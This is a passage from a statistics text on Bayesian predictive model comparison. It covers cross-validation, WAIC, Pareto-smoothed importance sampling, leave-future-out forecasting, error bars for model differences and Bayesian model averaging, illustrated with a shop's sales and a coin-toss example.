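where $y_{-i}$ stands for the data without observation $i$. To score the week with sales of 92, the shopkeeper fits the constant mean to the other three weeks. Their average is 102.7, so 92 is further from the forecast than it was when that week helped to set the mean.

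| Total log score of the four weeks | Constant mean | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting parameters, same data | −13.69 | −13.54 |
| Posterior predictive distribution, same data | −13.97 | −14.17 |
| AIC | −14.69 | −15.54 |
| WAIC | −14.50 | −15.22 |
| Leave-one-out | −14.53 | −15.57 |

The trend's small lead becomes a deficit of about one unit under leave-one-out cross-validation. AIC and WAIC, two formulas that correct the in-sample score without refitting, give similar deficits.

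Leave-one-out errs slightly in the other direction, because each forecast uses three weeks of data, while the model the shop will use is fitted to four. If the constant-mean model is right, then averaged over the data it could generate, the in-sample score of its predictive distribution is 0.80 higher than its score on four new weeks, and the leave-one-out score is 0.13 lower. With hundreds of observations, the leave-one-out error is negligible.

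Leave-one-out cross-validation works for any loss. In the shop's case, a shortage costs three times as much per unit as a leftover. For each of the four weeks, the shopkeeper can work out what she would have ordered based on the other three weeks' sales, and what that order would have cost. The average is 10.7 a week, compared with 8.0 if she uses all four weeks to set the order and then scores it on the same weeks. Both figures are below the 14.2 that the model predicts, because sales in these four weeks happened to vary less than a standard deviation of 10 implies. Cross-validation avoids scoring an order on the sales used to set it, but the estimate can still be too low or too high if the four weeks are unrepresentative.

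### K-fold, WAIC and AIC

Exact leave-one-out requires one fit per observation. K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K parts, usually ten, and forecasts each part from a model fitted to the rest. It needs only K fits, but each fit uses less data. In the shop example, two folds of two weeks would give a score 0.36 too low on average, compared with 0.13 for leave-one-out. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry consider this bias small next to the sampling noise once K is at least ten. The random division into folds adds more noise, which the forecaster can reduce by repeating the procedure with new divisions, though this takes more computing. Both forms of cross-validation assume that the left-out observations relate to the rest of the data as future observations will relate to the whole data set.

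AIC, the Akaike information criterion, takes the log score at the best-fitting parameters and subtracts the number of parameters, $k$. (Software usually multiplies the result by −2, so that lower is better.) The correction is exact for normal linear models with known variance and flat priors, which is why it works well in the shop example. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) explains why it fails elsewhere. An informative prior constrains the parameters and reduces overfitting, so subtracting all of $k$ overcorrects. A model of eight schools that treats the schools as similar has between one and eight effective parameters, depending on how similar they are. AIC also estimates the score of the plug-in forecast, whereas a Bayesian forecaster will use the posterior predictive distribution.

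WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, avoids both problems. It starts from the in-sample score of the posterior predictive distribution and subtracts an effective number of parameters, which it measures from the posterior itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_{\mathrm{waic}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid D) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Var}_{\theta \mid D}\big[\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\big].$$

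The variance is large for an observation whose probability depends heavily on the exact value of θ. The four variances add up to 0.53 for the constant-mean model and 1.05 for the trend model. WAIC and leave-one-out agree in large samples, but WAIC can be too optimistic in small ones. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry found it unreliable when the variance for any single observation exceeds 0.4.

They showed the failure with data from a study of a test-preparation programme in eight high schools. They multiplied the schools' estimated effects by factors from 0.1 to 4 and left the standard errors unchanged, so larger factors made the schools look more different. WAIC agreed with exact leave-one-out up to a factor of about 1.5, but the two increasingly disagreed beyond that. When schools differ widely, the other seven provide little information about the eighth, so a forecast made without the eighth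 school's result is vague. The posterior behind WAIC already includes that result, and a correction based on small variances cannot undo its influence.

### Leave-one-out from a single fit

A forecaster can also get the leave-one-out score from one fit without relying on WAIC's approximation. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior from all the data is proportional to the posterior without observation $i$, multiplied by the likelihood of that observation. Dividing by the likelihood therefore removes the observation again. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ are draws from the full posterior, each one gets the weight

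$$r_s = \frac{1}{p(y_i \mid \theta_s)},$$

and the weighted average of the likelihoods estimates the leave-one-out density:

$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \frac{\sum_s r_s\, p(y_i \mid \theta_s)}{\sum_s r_s} = \frac{S}{\sum_s 1/p(y_i \mid \theta_s)} .$$

Every product in the numerator equals one, so the estimate is the harmonic mean of the likelihoods. The method is importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to compute averages under another.

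Suppose a model has only four draws, and the observation's likelihoods under them are 0.20, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.40.

| Draw | Likelihood | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 12% |

The in-sample estimate is the plain average, 0.238. The weights add up to 21.5, so the leave-one-out estimate is 4/21.5 = 0.186. The third draw has almost half the weight because the observation was least likely under it. This is appropriate, since parameter values that fit the observation badly are more plausible when it is left out.

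The method's weakness is that a single draw can dominate the estimate. If a fifth draw gave the observation a likelihood of 0.001, its weight would be 1,000 and the estimate would fall from 0.186 to 0.005, while the plain average would fall only to 0.190. Such draws are rare, so one run may contain none and the next may contain two. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (Silva and Zanella, 2022) notes that the variance of the estimate can be infinite.

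Pareto smoothed importance sampling, or PSIS, replaces the most extreme weights with steadier ones. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, give the current version, which a computer repeats for each observation:

1. Compute the weights $r_s$ from the draws of the single fit and sort them.
2. Take the $M$ largest, where $M$ is the smaller of $0.2S$ and $3\sqrt{S}$. With 4,000 draws, $M$ is 189.
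3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. This is a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, with a shape parameter $k$ that measures how heavy the tail is.
4. Replace the $M$ weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, and cap them at the largest original weight.
5. Compute the weighted average of the likelihoods with the new weights, and take its logarithm.

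Smoothing adds some bias but greatly reduces variance. Whether the result is accurate enough depends on $k$. A tail with shape $k$ has finite moments only up to order $1/k$, so the variance of the weights is infinite when $k$ exceeds 0.5, and the mean is also infinite when $k$ exceeds 1. Between 0.5 and 1, the error of a plain average over $S$ draws shrinks in proportion to $S^{k-1}$. Halving the error takes four times as many draws at $k = 0.5$, ten times as many at 0.7 and about a thousand times as many at 0.9. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues therefore set the limit for $k$ at 0.7. With fewer than about 2,200 draws, the limit is lower, at $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$, or 0.67 for 1,000 draws.

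For the shop, we can calculate $k$ from the formulas. As θ moves away from $y_i$, the weight grows like $\exp((y_i-\theta)^2/200)$, while the posterior density falls like $\exp(-(\theta-100)^2/50)$. The probability of a weight above $t$ therefore falls roughly as $t^{-4}$, so $k = 1/4$ and importance sampling is safe. In the trend model, the same calculation gives $k = 0.3$ for the two middle weeks and $0.7$ for the first and last, which strongly influence a line fitted to only four points.

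A high $k$ thus also gives information about the data. Stan's *loo glossary* describes $k$ as a measure of an observation's influence, and lists misspecified models, outliers and data-entry mistakes as common causes of very high values. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry fitted a regression with normal errors to 21 days of measurements from a chemical plant, and the weights for one day had infinite variance. When they switched to an error distribution with heavier tails, both $k$ and the error of the estimate fell.

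### When refitting gives the wrong answer

If $k$ is too high for an observation, the usual advice is to refit the model without it. Researchers have also used refitting as the standard for judging the shortcuts. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested refitting itself and found that it sometimes fails badly.

Refitting the model without an observation gives posterior draws, and the average of the observation's likelihoods over those draws estimates its leave-one-out density. If the observation lies far out in the tail, only a few draws give it more than a tiny likelihood. Most runs miss those draws, so the average usually comes out too low. Even without outliers, noise in the density estimate makes its logarithm too low on average, by about half the squared relative error. A 10 per cent error in each density lowers each log score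 by only 0.005, but over 316 left-out groups that adds up to 1.6. Importance sampling has the opposite bias because it averages the reciprocals of the likelihoods, so its scores tend to be too high.

Vehtari and Bockting turn these two sources of error into a warning that a user can compute from a single run. They estimate the random error and the bias of the total score, square both, add them and take the square root. A user should accept the result only if this predicted error is below 1 nat, the unit of a log score in natural logarithms. For PSIS, every $k$ must also be at most 0.7. Because PSIS uses the same draws for every observation, its errors are correlated, and the estimate must allow for this. When it ignored the correlation, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true error in only 81 per cent of runs.

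To check the warnings, they needed reference values more accurate than refitting gives. Their "CV bridge" combines the draws from each refit with the draws from the full fit in a formula whose terms are bounded, so that no single draw can dominate. Averaged over 100 runs of 16,000 draws, it gave values accurate to about 0.1 nat, except in three cases, for which they used other methods. They then ran each method 100 times, each time with a new random seed and 4,000 draws, on up to 37 combinations of model and data set. They left out single observations in 19 of these and whole groups in the other 18.

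Refitting was accurate where the model suited the data and no left-out part had extreme influence. It failed in three situations. First, some models were too narrow for a few of the observations. The score was 17 nats too low for a Poisson model of cockroach counts and 78 nats too low for another model, where using four times as many draws reduced the error only to 69 nats. Second, small biases accumulated to 5 nats in a data set with 316 groups. Third, the score was about 48 nats too low for school data with up to 120 observations per pupil, because few random draws of a new pupil's parameters came anywhere near the left-out pupil's data.

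The predicted error was above 1 nat in every run of these failures, so a user who followed the rule would have rejected them all. The size of the prediction was less reliable, at 40 nats for the error of 78 nats. The rule also raised false alarms, rejecting nearly every run on two data sets where refitting was accurate to about 0.7 nat.

The $k$ threshold was the most useful check on PSIS. When $k$ exceeded 0.7, the predicted bias was usually 4 to 17 times too small. In six cases the predicted error was below 1 nat but the actual error was between 1.1 and 3.4 nats, and only the check on $k$ caught them. This is good evidence for the threshold, though it also rejected some accurate runs.

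Vehtari and Bockting recommend starting with the cheapest method and moving on only when its warning requires it:

1. Fit the model once to all the data.
2. Compute the PSIS estimate, and stop if every $k$ is at most 0.7 and the predicted error is below 1 nat.
3. If fewer than 8 per cent of the values of $k$ are too high, try moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws towards the leave-one-out posterior. If it brings those values below 0.7 and the predicted error is below 1 nat, accept the original PSIS estimate.
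4. Otherwise, draw once from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors, weighted so that each has about the same share.
5. If the model has separate parameters for each group, average over them by numerical integration and recompute.
6. As a last resort, refit for every left-out part and compute the CV bridge from the same draws.

Step 3 is the weakest. In the experiments, moment matching often lowered $k$ without improving the estimate, and on one data set 26 of the 35 runs accepted because of it were off by more than 1 nat. Step 5 removed most of the error in most of the grouped data sets, but the checks can miss a bad approximation to the integral. With a crude approximation, one model's score was 22 nats too low and every run still passed, because the same mistake entered every draw.

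The share of failures in these experiments does not measure how often the methods fail in practice, because Vehtari and Bockting deliberately picked hard cases. The 1-nat limit is also their choice. A user whose models differ by 20 nats can tolerate a larger error, and one who can already see that the Poisson model does not fit the cockroach counts has little reason to compute its score precisely. The experiments and the limit concern only errors of computation. Even when the computation is exact, there is still uncertainty from the limited number of observations, including uncertainty about the difference between two models.

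### Forecasting the future from the past only

Leave-one-out can mislead when the data form a time series. Suppose each week's sales equal the previous week's plus a random step with a standard deviation of 10. A forecast of next week's sales then has an error variance of 100. If the shopkeeper leaves out a week in the middle, the best guess is the average of the weeks on either side, and its error variance is only 50 because it also uses the later week's sales. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes leave-one-out on a time series as a measure of interpolation.

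Leave-future-out cross-validation uses only the past. The forecaster chooses a minimum number of observations, $L$, fits the model to the first $L$, and scores its forecast of the next one. She adds that observation to the data, refits, and forecasts the one after it, so that the window of past data expands until the series ends. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, write the score for forecasts of the next $M$ observations as

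$$\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_{\mathrm{lfo}} = \sum_{i=L}^{N-M} \log p(y_{i+1}, \dots, y_{i+M} \mid y_1, \dots, y_i).$$

With $M = 1$ and $L = 0$, the sum is the log probability of the whole series under the model, which determines the model's posterior probability. Forecasters usually start the sum later, because the first few forecasts depend mostly on the prior.

Refitting at every step takes a lot of computation, which Bürkner and colleagues reduce with the same smoothing method. They keep the draws from the last fit and weight each draw by the likelihood of the observations that have arrived since. The weights become more uneven as observations accumulate, so they refit the model when $k$ passes 0.7 and continue from the new draws. Working forwards matters because the older posterior is usually wider than the newer one and so covers it. In simulations with series of 200 observations, the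 forward method needed refits at no more than 3 per cent of steps, while a version that worked backwards from the full data needed up to 18 per cent.

One test of approximate leave-future-out cross-validation used 98 years of water levels in Lake Huron, from 1875 to 1972, and a model that predicts each year's level from the previous four. With forecasts starting after the first 20 years, the exact method gave a total log predictive density of −93.5 and the approximation gave −93.6, with 3 refits instead of 78. Leave-one-out gave −88.9, which is too optimistic by about 0.06 per forecast. On more than a thousand years of cherry blossom dates in Kyoto, leave-one-out was 5.4 too high over 727 forecasts, or less than 0.01 per forecast, but a total error of 5 can still reverse the ranking of two similar models. The error in leave-one-out depends on how much neighbouring observations help predict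 each other, and in the simulations it was largest for series with a trend.

Leave-future-out is also biased, because its early forecasts come from models fitted to short histories. The total therefore understates how well the model will do now that the history is long, especially for models with many parameters. A larger $L$ reduces this bias but leaves fewer forecasts to score. The forecasts scored must also look as far ahead as the forecasts that will be used. The Lake Huron model's one-year score does not measure its errors on four-year forecasts, and a shop that orders a month ahead should score forecasts a month ahead.

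### When conditions change

Every method so far assumes that past outcomes are representative of future ones. If only the mix of cases changes, the forecaster can correct for it by reweighting past losses. Suppose the shop's forecasts had an average loss of 5 in ordinary weeks and 15 in holiday weeks, and one week in five was a holiday week, so the overall average was 7. If half of next season's weeks are holiday weeks, the expected loss is 10. This correction requires past data on both kinds of week, and it assumes that the model's average loss on each kind stays the same.

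No division of the old data can show how a model will forecast after the relationship itself changes. If a competitor opens next door, for example, no past week shows how the model forecasts with a competitor there. Leave-future-out does better than leave-one-out only to the extent that similar changes have already happened, because its score then includes the errors the model made as they arrived. But the sum gives every period the same weight. In the cherry blossom series, the dates were fairly stable for centuries and have recently moved much earlier, so a model that does well on the stable centuries could have the better total but forecast next spring worse. Plotting the scores by date, or summing only the recent ones, would show this, but the comparison would be noisier.

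The predictions used to score a model can be very different from the ones it is meant to make. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025) uses leave-future-out scores to compare models that project crop yields under a changing climate. These scores measure how well each model forecasts one observation ahead, so they are a sensible check on the models but weak evidence of how well they predict yields in a climate that none of the data cover.

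### Leaving out whole groups

Many data sets consist of groups, such as several measurements for each patient or several weeks of sales for each shop. The forecaster then has to decide whether to predict another observation from a known group or the observations of a new group.

Suppose a chain's shops have long-run mean sales that vary around a known average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and each shop's weekly sales vary around its own mean with a standard deviation of 10. For a shop with four weeks of data, the forecast for the next week has a standard deviation of 11.1. For a shop that has not opened yet, it is 22.4, because there are no sales data from which to estimate that shop's mean. Cross-validation that leaves out one week at a time estimates the standard deviation at 11.4, which is close to the correct value for an existing shop but about half the correct value for a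 new one. To judge forecasts for new shops, the chain has to leave out all the weeks of one shop at a time.

Writing $b_g$ for the parameters of group $g$ and $\phi$ for those that all groups share, the score for a left-out group is the logarithm of

$$p(y_g \mid y_{-g}) = \int\!\!\int p(y_g \mid b_g, \phi)\, p(b_g \mid \phi)\, p(\phi \mid y_{-g})\, db_g\, d\phi .$$

The data from other groups affect the forecast only through $\phi$, which describes what groups are like in general. Two models can therefore rank differently in the two tests. A model that fits each shop's mean separately, with no common distribution, may forecast existing shops well but cannot give a useful forecast for a new one.

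PSIS often fails here because the full posterior for $b_g$ depends on the group's own data and the leave-group-out posterior does not, so the two barely overlap. In Vehtari and Bockting's experiments, PSIS scores for left-out groups were between 7 and 340 nats too high when they sampled $b_g$ along with the other parameters. When they integrated $b_g$ out first, the error fell to 0.38 nat or less in every case but one, a set of school data in which one pupil had 120 observations. Leaving that pupil out changed even the shared parameters so much that refitting and integration together still gave a score 30 nats too low.

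## Telling whether one model predicts better than another

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the shop's constant-mean model beat the straight-line trend by about one unit of log score. A different four weeks of sales would have given a different gap, so the shopkeeper needs an error bar for the gap before she relies on it.

### The standard error of a difference

Both models forecast the same weeks, so she can compare them week by week. For observation $i$, let $d_i$ be model A's leave-one-out log score minus model B's. The estimated difference and its standard error are

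$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^n d_i , \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (d_i - \bar d)^2}\, ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_i$. The standard error is the standard deviation of the weekly differences multiplied by $\sqrt n$.

| Week | Sales | Constant mean | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | −3.792 | −4.146 | 0.354 |
| 2 | 108 | −3.792 | −4.004 | 0.212 |
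| 3 | 96 | −3.472 | −3.593 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 104 | −3.472 | −3.826 | 0.354 |
| Total | | −14.53 | −15.57 | 1.04 |

The difference is 1.04, with a standard error of 0.23. Calculating a standard error for each total and combining them as if the totals were unrelated would have given 0.60. Pairing removes the variation that the models share, since a week with unusual sales lowers both scores.

The usual next step is to treat the true difference as normally distributed around $\hat\Delta$ with standard deviation SE. Under this normal approximation, the probability that B predicts better is $\Phi(-\hat\Delta/\mathrm{SE})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025) compares four regressions for the energy content of primate milk. The best one used body mass and the relative size of the neocortex. The model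 with body mass alone scored 3.9 lower (SE 1.6), and the model with neither variable scored 4.0 lower (SE 2.4). The approximation gives a 99 per cent probability that the body-mass model predicts worse than the best one, but only 95 per cent for the model with neither variable, because its SE is larger.

If two models cost the same to use and a forecaster must pick one, she should pick the one with the lower estimated loss, even if it is only 55 per cent likely to be better. Minimising expected loss does not require any particular level of confidence. The error bar matters when the better-scoring model costs more, when she could wait for more data, or when she could combine the two.

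For the shop, the normal approximation gives a probability of about 3 in a million that the trend predicts better. Four weeks of sales cannot justify that much confidence. If the true slope is zero, the leave-one-out difference has a standard deviation of 1.2 across different sets of four weeks, about five times the calculated standard error. The standard error is calculated as if the four weekly differences were independent, but each week's sales also help to fit the models that forecast the other three. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet showed in 2004 that no estimator of this variance is unbiased in general.

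The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981, does not assume normality. The computer draws $n$ random weights that sum to one, with every such set equally likely, and calculates $n$ times the weighted average of the $d_i$. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of negative results estimates the probability that B is better. The weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest $d_i$. In the shop's case every $d_i$ is positive, so every simulated total is positive, between 0.48 and 1.42, and the estimated probability that the trend is better is exactly zero.

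### Three cases in which the error bar misleads

Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, tested the normal approximation and the Bayesian bootstrap on simulated data. They compared a regression on one variable with a regression that added a second, and they varied the second variable's true effect and the number of observations (16 to 1,024). For each setting they simulated 2,000 data sets, computed the leave-one-out difference and its standard error, and measured the true difference on 4,000 fresh data sets. The normal approximation worked well with 128 observations and a clearly useful second variable. It was unreliable when the models made similar predictions, when the data contained an outlier that neither model could produce, and when there were few observations. The Bayesian bootstrap gave similar results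 and had no practical advantage.

Models with similar predictions are hard to compare because a chance pattern in the data can raise one model's estimated score while making its forecasts worse. Suppose the shop's true slope is zero, but by chance the four weeks of sales give a fitted slope of 8 units a week. Leave-one-out then favours the trend by about 0.5 on average, because each week's sales roughly follow the line through the others. On fresh sales for the same weeks, the constant mean would be better by about 1.0, because the fitted slope is so far from the true one.

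In Sivula and colleagues' simulations, the estimate and the truth were strongly negatively correlated when the second variable had no effect. More data did not make the error normally distributed. Its skewness approached about −2.8 as the number of observations grew, whereas a normal distribution has zero skewness. The same pattern appeared with Poisson and spline models and with ten-fold cross-validation. In a hierarchical model, however, the estimate and the truth were positively correlated.

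Choosing the wrong one of two models with similar predictions does little practical harm. Sivula and colleagues suggest examining the posterior for the extra term instead. The shop's slope has a posterior mean of 2.4 units a week and a standard deviation of 4.5, so a steep decline and a steep rise are both plausible. This posterior describes four weeks of evidence far better than a probability of 3 in a million does.

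Outliers bias the estimated difference between models. When Sivula and colleagues shifted one observation by 20 standard deviations in their simulations, the estimated difference was too large, too small or of the wrong sign, depending on the setting. A more accurate standard error would not have helped, because it would have put a narrower interval around the wrong value. They advise checking the models, and improving them if necessary, before comparing them.

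With few data (by one estimate, fewer than about 100 observations), the standard error of the difference in predictive loss is usually too small, and cross-validation cannot reliably detect small differences. If the models are similar or slightly misspecified, even 100 observations are not enough.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, recommend caution when the difference in elpd between two models is less than 4. With a standard error of 2, a difference of 4 corresponds to a 98 per cent probability, under the normal approximation, that the higher-scoring model predicts better. Below 4, they suggest combining the models if neither is a special case of the other, taking the more complex one if its priors are sensible, or keeping both. The shop's 1.04 is well below this limit, and the 3.9 in the milk example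 is just below it. The limit is a convention for judging whether a difference is real. A real difference can still be too small to be useful, since a difference of 4 over 10,000 observations is 0.0004 per forecast.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

When many models are compared, the highest estimated score tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is the model's true score plus an error, and the model with the highest estimate is likely to have a large positive error. If $K$ models are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the highest estimate is too high on average by the expected maximum of the $K$ errors, which is 0.56 standard errors for 2 models, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

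In practice, errors are usually correlated because all the models forecast the same observations, and this correlation reduces the bias. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large as with independent errors, about 1.25 standard errors for 100 models.

The selected model's score can overstate how well it will forecast, which is called selection-induced bias. The selected model may also forecast worse than another candidate, which is called overfitting in selection. When all the candidates are equally good, only selection-induced bias can occur.

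Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, point out that a selection method can work well even if its scores are biased. If every score were too low by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct. Low noise in the scores matters more, because noise can change the ranking.

They tested this with simulated data containing 100 possible predictors, of which 15 affected the outcome. The predictors came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within each group, and noise made up 30 per cent of the outcome's variance. They generated 50 data sets for each correlation and each sample size of 100, 200 and 400 observations, and scored the chosen models on 1,000 new observations. Most of the ten methods used forward search, which starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most. A complete forward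 search over 100 variables scores 5,050 models, so noise has many chances to affect the choice.

On average, no selection method forecast better than the benchmark, which combined the candidate models weighted by their posterior probabilities. With 100 observations, six methods often chose models that forecast about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse: ten-fold cross-validation, WAIC, an older criterion called DIC, and three squared-error criteria, including Gelfand and Ghosh's with $k = 1$. These methods performed reasonably only with 400 observations.

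The most probable model and the median probability model did much better, as did two methods that compare each candidate with the benchmark. Projection was the most accurate of these four, especially with 100 observations, when it came close to the benchmark with about 10 to 15 variables. Its accuracy also varied least between data sets. Part of its advantage came from how it sets the parameters. When Piironen and Vehtari ranked the variables by inclusion probability instead, the smaller models still forecast better if fitted by projection than if fitted directly to the data.

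The simulation favoured the benchmark because the true set of variables was among the candidates. The benchmark also forecast best on five real data sets, where this was not guaranteed. These ranged from 1,992 observations of local crime rates with 102 variables to 54 observations of ovarian cancer with 1,536 variables. The median probability model did badly on the two cancer data sets, where almost every variable had an inclusion probability below one half. Projection was the most reliable selection method overall, but its stopping rule was arbitrary. The rule chose the smallest model that removed 95 per cent of the empty model's divergence from the benchmark, which gave too few variables on some data sets and too many on others.

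A forecaster can remove most of the selection-induced bias by repeating the whole search inside cross-validation. For each fold, she selects a model using only the remaining data and then scores it on that fold. Ten folds require ten complete searches, and if the search itself uses cross-validation, each search fits each candidate model several times.

McLatchie and Vehtari propose a cheaper correction that uses only the scores from the original search. They measure how far each of the $K$ candidates is ahead of a baseline model and estimate the spread $\hat\sigma_K$ of these leads from the upper half of them. If none of the candidates is really better than the baseline, the best lead should be about

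$$\hat\sigma_K\, \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{2K}\right).$$

With 100 candidates and a spread of 1.5, the formula gives an expected best lead of 3.9 from chance alone, so a best lead of 3 would not be evidence that any candidate beats the baseline. In that case, McLatchie and Vehtari recommend combining the models instead of choosing one, unless the models are nested. In simulations with no useful variables, the formula closely matched the average best lead over 100 repetitions.

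In a forward search they also subtract 1.5 times this quantity from any improvement that falls below it. The factor of 1.5 comes from a negative correlation between estimated and true performance in a single published example, so it is only a rule of thumb. The correction was too small in simulations with as many variables as observations, and too large on one of four real data sets. It still located the point where extra variables stopped helping, and it takes seconds or minutes, while a search can take hours. For nested models they still recommend projection when the forecaster can use it.

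### Forecasts made in sequence

Economists usually judge forecasts by the losses they produce over time, and the standard tool is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Let $d_t$ now be the loss of forecast 1 minus the loss of forecast 2 in period $t$, and let $\bar d$ be its average over $T$ periods. The test asks whether the expected difference is zero, using

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 / T}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1} \hat\gamma_k ,$$

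where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart, and $h$ is the number of periods the forecasts look ahead. In large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The test needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it works for surveys and for models whose details are secret. It also works for any loss. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) applies it to proper scores of whole distributions.

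The covariances matter when forecasts are made more than one period ahead. Suppose the shop forecasts sales two weeks ahead. The forecast made in week 1 for week 3 and the forecast made in week 2 for week 4 both miss any lasting change in week 3, so their errors are correlated. Ideal forecasts made $h$ or more periods apart have no such unforeseen changes in common, so the sum stops at $h-1$.

Suppose the differences for 100 such forecasts have an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If they are independent, the standard error is 0.15 and the statistic is 2.0, which is just significant. If the differences in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.4, $\hat\sigma^2$ rises from 2.25 to 4.05 and the standard error rises to 0.20, so the statistic falls to 1.5.

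The test declares too many winners in small samples. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares models of Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold. It multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and compares the result with a Student's t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. For 44 forecasts made eight periods ahead, the factor is 0.83.

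The problem is harder when the differences stay correlated for much longer than $h$ periods. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated 50 periods in which two flawed forecasts were equally accurate on average. One forecast followed a predictor variable but ignored a constant, and the other always gave the long-run average. With a common choice of variance estimate, the test wrongly found a difference in 5 per cent of simulations when the predictor's correlation from one period to the next was 0, 15 per cent when it was 0.8, and 50 per cent when it was 0.95. They then made one forecast better by a fixed amount. The test detected this in 87 per cent of simulations at a correlation of 0 but in only 16 per cent at 0.8, where its false alarm rate was already 15 per cent.

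Loss differences are especially prone to strong autocorrelation when the benchmark is crude. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 per cent, the approximate target, over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the model's mean squared error was 0.135 and the benchmark's was 1.418. But inflation stayed below 2 per cent for years, so the benchmark made similar errors quarter after quarter, and the correlation between successive loss differences was 0.86. The statistic for testing equal accuracy ranged from 2.1 to 4.8 depending on how they estimated the variance. With one type of estimator, the settings least prone to false positives gave no significant difference at the 5 per cent level. It can therefore be harder to show a significant improvement over a bad benchmark than over a good one. Coroneo and Iacone advise checking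 the loss differences for strong autocorrelation before using the test.

*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes that the test also treats unusually large gains and losses alike, since both increase the variance. A model that usually ties with its rival and occasionally beats it by a lot may therefore get a low statistic, even if those occasions matter most to the user.

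## Averaging models by their posterior probability

A forecaster who cannot tell which of several models predicts best can take a weighted average of their forecasts. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by its posterior probability of being the true one. The resulting mixture is the reference model of the M-closed case.

### From the data to the weights

The weights depend on each model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the whole data set before any of it arrives. For model $M_k$ with parameters $\theta_k$ it is

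$$p(D \mid M_k) = \int p(D \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k .$$

The integral averages the likelihood over the prior, whereas a posterior predictive distribution averages over the posterior. Bayes' theorem combines the marginal likelihood with the prior probability of the model, and the result is the model's weight in the averaged forecast:

$$p(M_k \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(D \mid M_j)\, p(M_j)}, \qquad p(\tilde y \mid D) = \sum_k p(\tilde y \mid D, M_k)\, p(M_k \mid D).$$

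Suppose four tosses of a coin give heads, heads, tails, heads. In one model, the coin is fair. In the other, the probability of heads, θ, is unknown and has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The probability of the data is 1/16 under the fair-coin model and $\int_0^1 \theta^3 (1-\theta)\, d\theta = 1/20$ under the unknown-bias model. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, their posterior probabilities are 0.556 and 0.444. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5 under the fair-coin model and 2/3 under the other, so the averaged forecast is 0.574.

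The unknown-bias model has the lower marginal likelihood even though one of its values, θ = 0.75, fits the tosses better than a fair coin does. That value gives the data a probability of 0.105, but the prior also covers values that fit badly, such as 0.1. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, write the marginal likelihood as the highest likelihood multiplied by an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the prior puts more weight on values that fit poorly. For the unknown-bias model, this factor is 0.05/0.105, or about 0.47.

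### A running log score

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each given those before it. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the leave-future-out score for one-step-ahead forecasts, with no initial observations set aside:

$$\log p(D \mid M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, M_k).$$

For the coin, the table shows the probability that each forecast gave to the toss that came next.

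| Toss | Outcome | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Average of the two | Probability of the fair-coin model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.583 | 0.429 |
| 3 | Tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.357 | 0.600 |
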